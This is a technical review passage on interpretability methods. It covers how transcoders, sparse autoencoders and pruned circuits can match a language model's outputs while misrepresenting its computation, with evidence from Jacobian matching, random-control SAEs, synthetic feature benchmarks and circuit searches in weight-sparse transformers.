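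The Gemma example is still weaker evidence than the Boolean one, because nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence. The researchers concede that Gemma may use a shallow lookup and that the per-layer transcoders may have introduced an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different sources, so differences in training could explain some of their disagreement. In their abstract, the researchers call the language-model evidence preliminary.

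### Matching the layer's derivatives

If a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by the wrong steps, one remedy, suggested by Olah, is to make it match the layer's Jacobian as well. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value layer, the Jacobian at $p$ has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, since each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature with $w = 2$ gives the same outputs at $p$, but it fills the Jacobian's whole three-by-three block for the first three numbers with 2s.

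Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive in a large model. Olah therefore multiplies both by the same random vector and penalises the difference between the results, which gives the same answer on average up to a constant factor and is cheap to compute.

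In the toy model, Jacobian matching largely solved the problem. The datapoint feature disappeared, and the features for the first three numbers remained only slightly rotated. Jacobian matching should in principle expose the Boolean shortcut too. When both XORs are true, a small change in $e$ changes the second-layer neuron's output by the same amount, but the CLT has no active second-layer features to respond.

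Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the Jacobian penalty without learning the right steps, by acquiring features with very large weights and very negative thresholds. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to the usual sparsity penalty, but they would have a large effect on the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features helps prevent this.

A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable in a real model. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian has one large component for that feature and nine small ones from the other things those neurons represent. A good explanation of the feature should ignore the small ones. Nobody has a rule for how much mismatch to tolerate, so a Jacobian score would need careful interpretation, just as loss and KL divergence do.

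### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used Jacobians to examine transcoders that other researchers had trained. They first noticed that many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons in the original layer. They call a feature a neuron feature if the direction it responds to and the direction it writes both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of one neuron.

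Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were usually a small part of the dictionary but were active much more often than the rest. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, for example, they made up 9% of the dictionary and 64% of all activations. They were rare in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then measured how well each transcoder's Jacobian aligned with the original layer's, on a scale where 1 means the two have the same pattern of entries. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did the neuron features alone. All the other features together scored only about 0.05, although they include most of the dictionary and a good share of the activity.

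Comparing individual features somewhat favours neuron features, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. A correct feature spread over ten neurons would compare poorly with a feature that copies one neuron. But this can't fully explain the 0.05, since the contributions of correct features should add up to a recognisable part of the Jacobian. Olah's point about small leftover components applies here, so a score of 1 is unrealistic even for a good transcoder.

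Two other results suggest that the remaining features come more from training than from the layer. First, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in nearly all their settings, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million had a close match in the other dictionary of the pair. Counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for positive and once for negative activations, gives a similar number, 20,480. Second, in one of the two kinds of transcoder they trained, the remaining features had often stayed close to their random starting directions. Most active features in the other kind had moved away from theirs, so this second result depends on the training method.

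They also started some transcoders from the directions of the layer's neurons instead of random ones. These converged faster to the same loss, but features aligned with neurons accounted for 95% of activity, compared with 65% from a random start. The starting point changed which features the transcoders learned, a difference that could not be detected from the final loss.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used neurons directly instead of a transcoder, keeping only the most active ones in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders for this purpose, and at first the new results agreed. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear correction per layer, the reduced model had a lower KL divergence from the original than the transcoders did, even though its reconstruction error remained much higher.

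Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, since explained variance includes variation that later layers don't use. But they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, and the transcoders apparently had no such training. A transcoder with a similar correction might have closed the gap.

Their results don't show that the other features are useless. Transcoders detected specific two-word phrases far better than neurons. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the target phrase for 75.6% of phrases with a transcoder and almost none with neurons. It remains unclear whether the original model uses such features or the transcoder constructs them.

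Nearly all of this evidence is about Jacobians, which describe responses to very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a larger intervention on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. They also examined two CLTs and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any neuron. They present this result as preliminary, but it fits the Boolean example.

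### Replacing some layers and not others

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers at once could let the replacements compensate for one another. An early replacement might produce the wrong activations, and a later one might have learned to correct them. The final output would look fine, even though neither replacement does the same job as the layer it replaced.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained their replacements to prevent this. They wanted to know what changed when further training turned a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, into one that reasons at length before answering. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the earlier model's MLP and added a small transcoder, called an adapter, to supply the difference between that MLP and the reasoning model's. They took the attention layers from the reasoning model.

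The training objective combined the usual terms for KL divergence, activation error and sparsity with a bridging loss. To compute the bridging loss, Hu and colleagues ran the first few layers of one model, passed the activations to the remaining layers of the other, and measured the KL divergence of the output from the reasoning model's. They did this in both directions, switching models at a random layer. An adapter layer therefore had to work with original layers before or after it, as well as with other adapters.

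The resulting models were close to the original. With an average of 10 active features per layer, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% of tokens, compared with 28.5% without adapters. Replacing only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all of them. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that each adapter approximates its own layer instead of relying on later adapters to correct its errors.

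They also trained an adapter model without the bridging loss. Its activation error remained very low, but the KL divergence rose when they mixed its layers with the original model's. The rise was largest when they replaced only the last few layers, which then received activations from original layers instead of from other adapters. So low activation error does not rule out that layers depend on small differences in activations that only other adapters supply.

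A good result on the mixed models is less informative for adapters trained with the bridging loss, because they were trained to produce that result. The test also measures only output fidelity, even though it does so for many combinations of layers. A datapoint feature inside a single layer would pass if its output were accurate on the data used. But the test can catch steps that move from one layer to another. For example, if a mixed model combines the Boolean network's own first layer with only the CLT's second-layer features, nothing in it computes the answer.

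Hu and colleagues also intervened on the reasoning model itself. They had traced its use of words like "wait" to 2.4% of the adapters' features. Suppressing those features in the original model made its responses shorter, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This is better evidence about the reasoning model than any comparison of outputs, because the adapters predicted the effect of changing the model they were meant to explain.

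### Testing an attribution graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use the same kind of test. They draw an attribution graph for each prompt they study, showing how much each active feature of the replacement model contributes to later features and to the output. They treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

In work by the same group, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph includes a feature for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason to expect this result if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

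To test how reliable the graphs are in general, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the effects implied by the graphs and the observed effects was 0.72, where 1 means identical order.

They also compared the whole replacement model with the original. They used the version of the replacement that matches the original exactly on the prompt, so any difference had to come from how the models responded to a change. They made the same change in both and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which is the error between two vectors of equal length with that similarity. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts. Two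 models with identical outputs on a prompt could therefore respond quite differently to the same change.

As Ameisen and colleagues made the CLT larger, its reconstruction error fell and its predictions agreed with the original model's more often. But its responses to changes became slightly less faithful in direction, and their errors in magnitude grew. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results for direction. Their squared error was lower than the CLTs' after one layer but built up slightly faster after that.

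Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Researchers suppress A by changing the original model's activations along the direction that A writes, then measure B by applying the transcoder's weights to those activations. With attention patterns frozen, B falls almost automatically, whether or not the original model uses either feature. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted. Some of the agreement behind the 0.72 presumably comes from such direct effects.

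The interventions in their case studies were also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several related features together, often by much more than their normal activations, and reported the layer at which the effect was largest. This is enough to show that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but it leaves untested most of the graph's estimates of how strong thousands of individual connections are.

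Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical objection that applies to all these replacements. Matching outputs tests behaviour, so it can reveal only differences between mechanisms that affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that scientists study in place of a person. Conclusions carry over only if the substitute resembles the original in the relevant ways, which researchers often assume without checking.

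In one method, a language model describes an activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description might first list where the activation occurs, on apologetic words such as "sorry", and then say that its purpose is to break bad news gently. The second model may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about the purpose could be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction. So a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does.

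Šekrst and Geld are a little unfair to CLTs when they write that researchers consider one faithful if its outputs match the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs to match every MLP layer, and they define mechanistic faithfulness by responses to changes. Šekrst and Geld's assessment of the Dallas intervention seems right, though. The original model answered "Sacramento", so if the replacement had the wrong mechanism, its prediction would probably have failed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder. The result shows that pushing the original model in the "California" direction has the expected effect, but it doesn't prove that the model would have divided up its own computation as the transcoder does.

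### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Interventions require access to the original model's internals, which most companies don't give to outsiders. A researcher might therefore study an open model that gives similar answers and hope that the findings apply to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using tasks with two possible answers. It removed parts of the input one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's preference between the answers. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the input had led to it, so their matching answers overstated how similar they were.

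This is a looser substitution than a transcoder, since nobody trained these models to imitate one another layer by layer. Inside the open models, signals such as attention patterns were very similar from one model to the next, but they poorly predicted which parts of the input mattered. Removing parts of the input tests this directly and also works on a closed model, although it shows only what the model responds to and not the steps in between.

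## Sparse dictionaries compared with known features and random controls

An SAE is meant to explain less than a transcoder, but it can still be wrong, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. If a layer stores "red" and "square" as separate directions, a dictionary with one feature for red squares reconstructs a red square perfectly. It also uses one active feature instead of the correct dictionary's two, so it looks better on a plot of error against L0.

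A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations made from features they chose, or compare trained SAEs with SAEs in which some parts were kept random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does both.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 randomly chosen features, each with a strength of around 1. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

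When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. A TopK SAE keeps exactly 20 features for every input, while a BatchTopK SAE only has to average 20 over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

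In a second version, a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of real models. The most common were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So the TopK SAE presumably had the right directions for nearly all activations, and the others for little more than half, even though explained variance was the same for all of them.

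The test is unusually crowded, though, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active at once. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, positive or negative. Across 20 active features, these overlaps add up to a false reading of about 0.45 on a typical absent feature, compared with about 1 on a present one. About 40 absent features would read as high as a present one by chance, so a simple encoder would often pick the wrong features even if it had all the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder still, because real features are correlated. But real activations also have far more dimensions, which makes features easier to tell apart.

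### Fewer active features than the model uses

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 to the true value, which nobody knows for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that if L0 is too low, the correct dictionary has a higher reconstruction error than an incorrect one. Their artificial activations had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, a trained SAE learned the wrong features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that they built from the true features and held to the same L0.

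A smaller example shows why. Suppose A and B are perpendicular features of strength 1. Of the inputs that contain either feature, a quarter contain only A, a quarter only B, and half contain both. The dictionary can use only one feature per input, at whatever strength fits best.

| Input | Squared error with features A and B | Squared error with features 2A + B and A + 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
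| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The second dictionary has less than half the error, but neither of its features corresponds to a single concept.

Training makes this worse because it minimizes reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized one SAE with the correct dictionary but set its L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away from that dictionary. They conclude that researchers who compare methods by plotting error against sparsity would reject one that found the true features. They also believe that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but leaves many of them intact.

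To help choose L0, they suggest measuring how much an SAE's directions overlap. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0, and in Gemma 2 2B, SAEs also did best on probing at the L0 selected this way. Their argument concerns squared error, so the mixed dictionary might do better or worse on loss and KL divergence, depending on what later layers do with A and B.

### SynthSAEBench

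*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at a time. Some features occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" would occur only with "dog", and many are correlated. The space is also much less crowded, so by the same calculation as before, an absent feature would almost never read as high as a present one.

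They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the models they describe. They then paired the SAE's directions one-to-one with true directions and measured how closely each pair matched, and how well each SAE feature detected its true counterpart.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but poor feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery but poor explained variance, in line with their results on SAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Apparently these SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

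No SAE fully recovered the features. The best SAE scored about 0.88 at detecting them, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers reached 0.974, so the information was present in the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking:

| SAE, with an L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
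|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here explained variance ranked the SAEs in the same order as recovery, and the Matryoshka SAE came last on recovery instead of first. The two groups used different training settings and measured recovery differently, which may explain the conflict. Explained variance can predict recovery well in one comparison and poorly in another, and with a real model, researchers cannot directly check which case applies.

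Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the benchmark on the assumption behind SAEs, that features are directions that add together. They argue that an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work in a real model. But they acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so the benchmark is better for exposing failures than for estimating how common they are.

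### SAEs with random parts

For their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three controls on 500 million tokens of web text. The first control had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random while its encoder learned when to activate each one. The second had a frozen encoder, so each feature responded to a random pattern, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the decoder directions. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

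If the usual scores showed that an SAE had found meaningful features, they reasoned, trained SAEs should beat these controls easily. Their summary reports much smaller gaps for the best controls: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is the test that moves Paris to Japan. But these figures come from different controls, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma show:

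| SAE, with an L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder held near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control came close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across all three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each kind had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the trained SAEs and the controls were equal.

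Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when features are active, which the SAE's encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for these tests, because its encoder was still trained. An SAE with a frozen encoder is the better control, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 on probing, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

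Even so, random patterns score 0.638, which is well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck, and the probing test picks the best one. A probing score is therefore hard to interpret without a random control.

The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In the Llama model, one control failed completely in training, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. The test could therefore hardly have separated good features from bad ones in that layer.

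### What a direction can learn at a cosine of 0.8

The most successful control is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has turned by about 37 degrees. It equals 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can set. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a given starting direction, so training can give each SAE feature a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any true feature. Among the dictionary's 73,728 random directions, the best match to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1.

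Korznikov and colleagues argue that this control is very unlikely to have found true features. They calculate that the chance that any of its directions could reach an arbitrary feature is less than one in $10^{315}$. But this is the chance of reaching the feature exactly, and the control would still have learned a great deal if its directions reached a similarity of 0.6 with true features.

They also tried stricter limits. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, while the causal editing score fell less, to 0.681. They take this stability as evidence that the editing test does not depend on learned directions. However, at that limit a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.31 to a chosen feature, about three times the best random match. Completely freezing the decoder at random directions of the same kind lowered the editing score to 0.562, so much of the control's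 success seems to come from what it could learn.

The controls are more convincing as a criticism of the scores than as evidence that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and comparing the results on each measure. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar control, with five random-decoder SAEs alongside five ordinary ones.

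In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls the frozen controls complementary to the paper's audit of SAEBench's measures. On SAEs trained on artificial data, probing scores generally rose with the true quality of the features. On some tasks, however, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test can therefore rank SAEs in roughly the right order and still give high scores to poor ones, which helps explain the frozen results.

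On another SAEBench measure, which tests whether removing features corrects a classifier's bias, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly and fluctuated least during training, but this doesn't show that it measures whether the features are right.

A stricter interpretability test may separate trained features from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored features on passages written to fit the name of a different feature. SAE features wrongly matched 2–4% of these passages, versus 36–66% for neurons and random directions, which are active on almost any text. But the random directions had no learned thresholds, so they were a weaker baseline than a frozen encoder would be.

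### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

A control with a high explained variance might still damage the model's output, so Korznikov and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. They describe the frozen encoders and decoders as only modestly worse than trained SAEs. The control whose decoder was kept near its starting values closely matched, and sometimes beat, trained ReLU SAEs. That comparison favors the control, since ReLU SAEs are an older design that reconstructs less well than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Still, an SAE can evidently reach a low KL divergence without learning its directions freely.

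The effect of an error in the activations depends on its direction as well as its size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activations. In every layer, the reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Scaling the original activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the reconstructions' lengths do not explain the difference.

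Gurnee raised the possibility that random points were a bad baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 200 of 2,000 perpendicular directions. A random error is spread evenly across all 2,000, so only about a tenth of its squared length falls in those 200. An SAE's error is the part of a real activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it may lie mostly in the 200 directions that later layers respond to.

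Later work supports this explanation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the difference disappeared in two follow-up studies that used another kind of random baseline. SAE errors may therefore not be unusually harmful.

Even a disproportionate rise in KL divergence wouldn't show that an SAE has the wrong features. If it had learned every direction correctly but got the strengths slightly wrong, its errors would lie along the directions the model uses and would raise KL divergence more than random errors would.

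The same reasoning may help explain the causal editing result. If later layers are mostly unaffected by random directions, then the random part of each direction in the third control had little effect, and the learned part could produce the edits.

### Random networks and repeated training

The controls so far put random parts in the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

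A random transformer still receives real text, and its activations carry information about which words are present, so an SAE could correctly find a feature for a particular word. A high interpretability score would then not be evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned.

Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starts. If the activations determined the right dictionary, both runs should learn the same features. EleutherAI's *SAE seed similarity* reports that only about 53% of features had a close counterpart in the other SAE, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. Many of the unshared features were interpretable.

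Agreement between dictionaries can also develop much more slowly than reconstruction. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, when the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 further passes, to 2.44 times the random level. Korznikov and colleagues saw a related pattern in an SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

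The amount of agreement depends on whether researchers match features by direction, by activation pattern, or by how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that even when SAEs reconstruct activations exactly, two features can have the same direction but unrelated activations, or perpendicular directions but identical activation patterns. Comparing the effects of removing features comes closer to measuring what the model uses.

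Training SAEs several times can reveal a difference between trained and random models that interpretability scores don't show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had high interpretability scores, but their features did not recur from one run to the next. With the trained GPT-2, the share of features that recurred reliably grew as the SAEs were trained on more text, though some features never became stable.

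A feature that recurs in every run may be one the model doesn't use. For example, when L0 is too low, 2A + B and A + 2B give a lower error than A and B, so separate runs could agree on the same wrong pair.

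## Circuits cut out of language models, tested on nonsense and new inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching for the smallest set of a model's parts that still does a task. A network with 10,000 parts has more than $10^{87}$ subsets of 30, and some of them may do the task in a way that the full network never does, even though they are made of its own parts.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

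In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training small transformers on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections that a person could hope to follow them.

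They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over the training text (mean ablation). They trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

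Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in an ordinary, dense model, when the two models had the same loss on their training text. Gao and colleagues also claimed that the circuits reflect what the models compute. They showed that a circuit could do its task with everything else mean-ablated, and that removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance. The second result shows that the full model needs those nodes, but not that they do the same job there as in the circuit.

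The best evidence came from three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand, which took about a day each. One determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. According to their interpretation, the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

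Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

### A small circuit for a nonsense task

In 2026, a researcher repeated the main experiments on models trained on short stories, with three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of the tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The researcher switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation.

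In one task, the model had to continue a clause about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No ordinary text follows this rule, so the model is very unlikely to have learned it. Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means the circuit gave the nonsense answer a probability of about 95%.

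The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is still very few, and someone who saw only the loss and the size would conclude that the model contains a neat mechanism for choosing between "is" and "when" by gender. Similarly, earlier work on images found that choosing which parts of a network with random weights to keep was enough to get good performance.

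The search could find a circuit for the nonsense task because it minimised the loss on answers the researcher had chosen. Minimising KL divergence from the full model would not have favoured this circuit, since the full model doesn't give those answers.

### Parts that change their role

One of the circuits for the real pronoun task got the right answer in a different way from the full model. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token to determine how much information to take from each. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. The circuit had none of that head's query or key nodes, which the full model uses to find the name, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit could still do the task because the nodes that carry the information responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words,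 so an average over the whole text was mostly information about the name.

Pruning changed what other nodes represented. In a second task, the pronoun had to match the first of two names. One node in the circuit was positive at the final token only if the first name was female, and it then lowered the score for "him". In the full model, its value at that token did not depend on the first name. In a circuit for predicting question marks, one node distinguished questions from statements, but it did not do so in the full model.

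Pruning left these nodes' weights unchanged but removed much of their input, so a description based on the pruned model alone would have been clear but wrong. The check requires only recording a node's activations in both models.

### Prompts that separate two rules

The task with two names also showed what happens on new inputs. The researcher searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, such as "when Mia was late, Leo called", where the next word should be "her". Two rules give the right answer on every such prompt. One matches the pronoun to the first name, and the other picks the opposite of the second name's gender. They disagree when both names have the same gender:

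| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, with probabilities calculated over only "him" and "her". It must therefore have relied mainly on the first rule.

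The researcher ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many scored close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had used only the second rule. Others did much better. The loss on the original prompts did not reveal this difference.

The model may use the second rule a little, since it scores slightly lower on same-gender prompts. Even so, a circuit that contains only that rule badly misrepresents how the model usually gets its answer.

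### How removing parts can help

A search for the smallest circuit can miss parts that cancel one another, like the extra sin(x) and −sin(x) components in Redwood's example. Suppose three parts of a model add 2, 5 and −5 to its preference for the right answer, for a total of 2. The search would discard the second and third, since removing both leaves the total at 2. But removing only the second would change the total to −3, and removing only the third would change it to 7.

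A search can also use this to create a preference that the full model doesn't have. If thousands of parts each make "is" more likely or less likely, the search can keep a few that make it more likely and remove enough of the others. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested this explanation for the pruning results after seeing similar effects in their own work.

A circuit can also get a low loss because of layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the transformer computes its logits. Suppose the full model's stream has length 20 and a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. Dividing by the length reduces that component to 0.1. A circuit might supply a component of only 0.5, but with most of the other signals gone, the length might be 1. The component would then still be 0.5 after division, five times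 as strong as in the full model, although the circuit supplied only a quarter of the original signal.

To prevent this, the researcher saved the amounts by which the full model divides its activations and reused them in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's component would be 0.5 / 20 = 0.025. With the normalisation frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

On the test with two names, freezing made the circuits do better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but, to the researcher's surprise, worse in the smaller one. One possible reason is that all 100 runs for a given model used the same search settings, which may have happened to suit one model better than the other. The researcher still thinks freezing is right in principle because it closes an obvious loophole, but it doesn't guarantee finding the right circuit.

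All these results are about the pruning, not sparse training itself. The researcher thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits than zeroing, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. Since Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, the failures don't directly show that their published circuits are wrong.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) gives evidence for sparse training that does not depend on pruned circuits. A language model wrote a short explanation of when a given weight matters, and the researchers tested it on new data. By this measure, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformers were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

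### Removing parts in every combination

If the parts outside a circuit don't matter, removing any selection of them, not just all of them at once, should leave the output unchanged. In the example with 2, 5 and −5, removing one part at a time is enough to expose the mistake. Parameter decomposition applies this test while identifying the parts.

The method splits a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A separate network estimates how important each of these parts is at each position in the text, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with partly ablated weights

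$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

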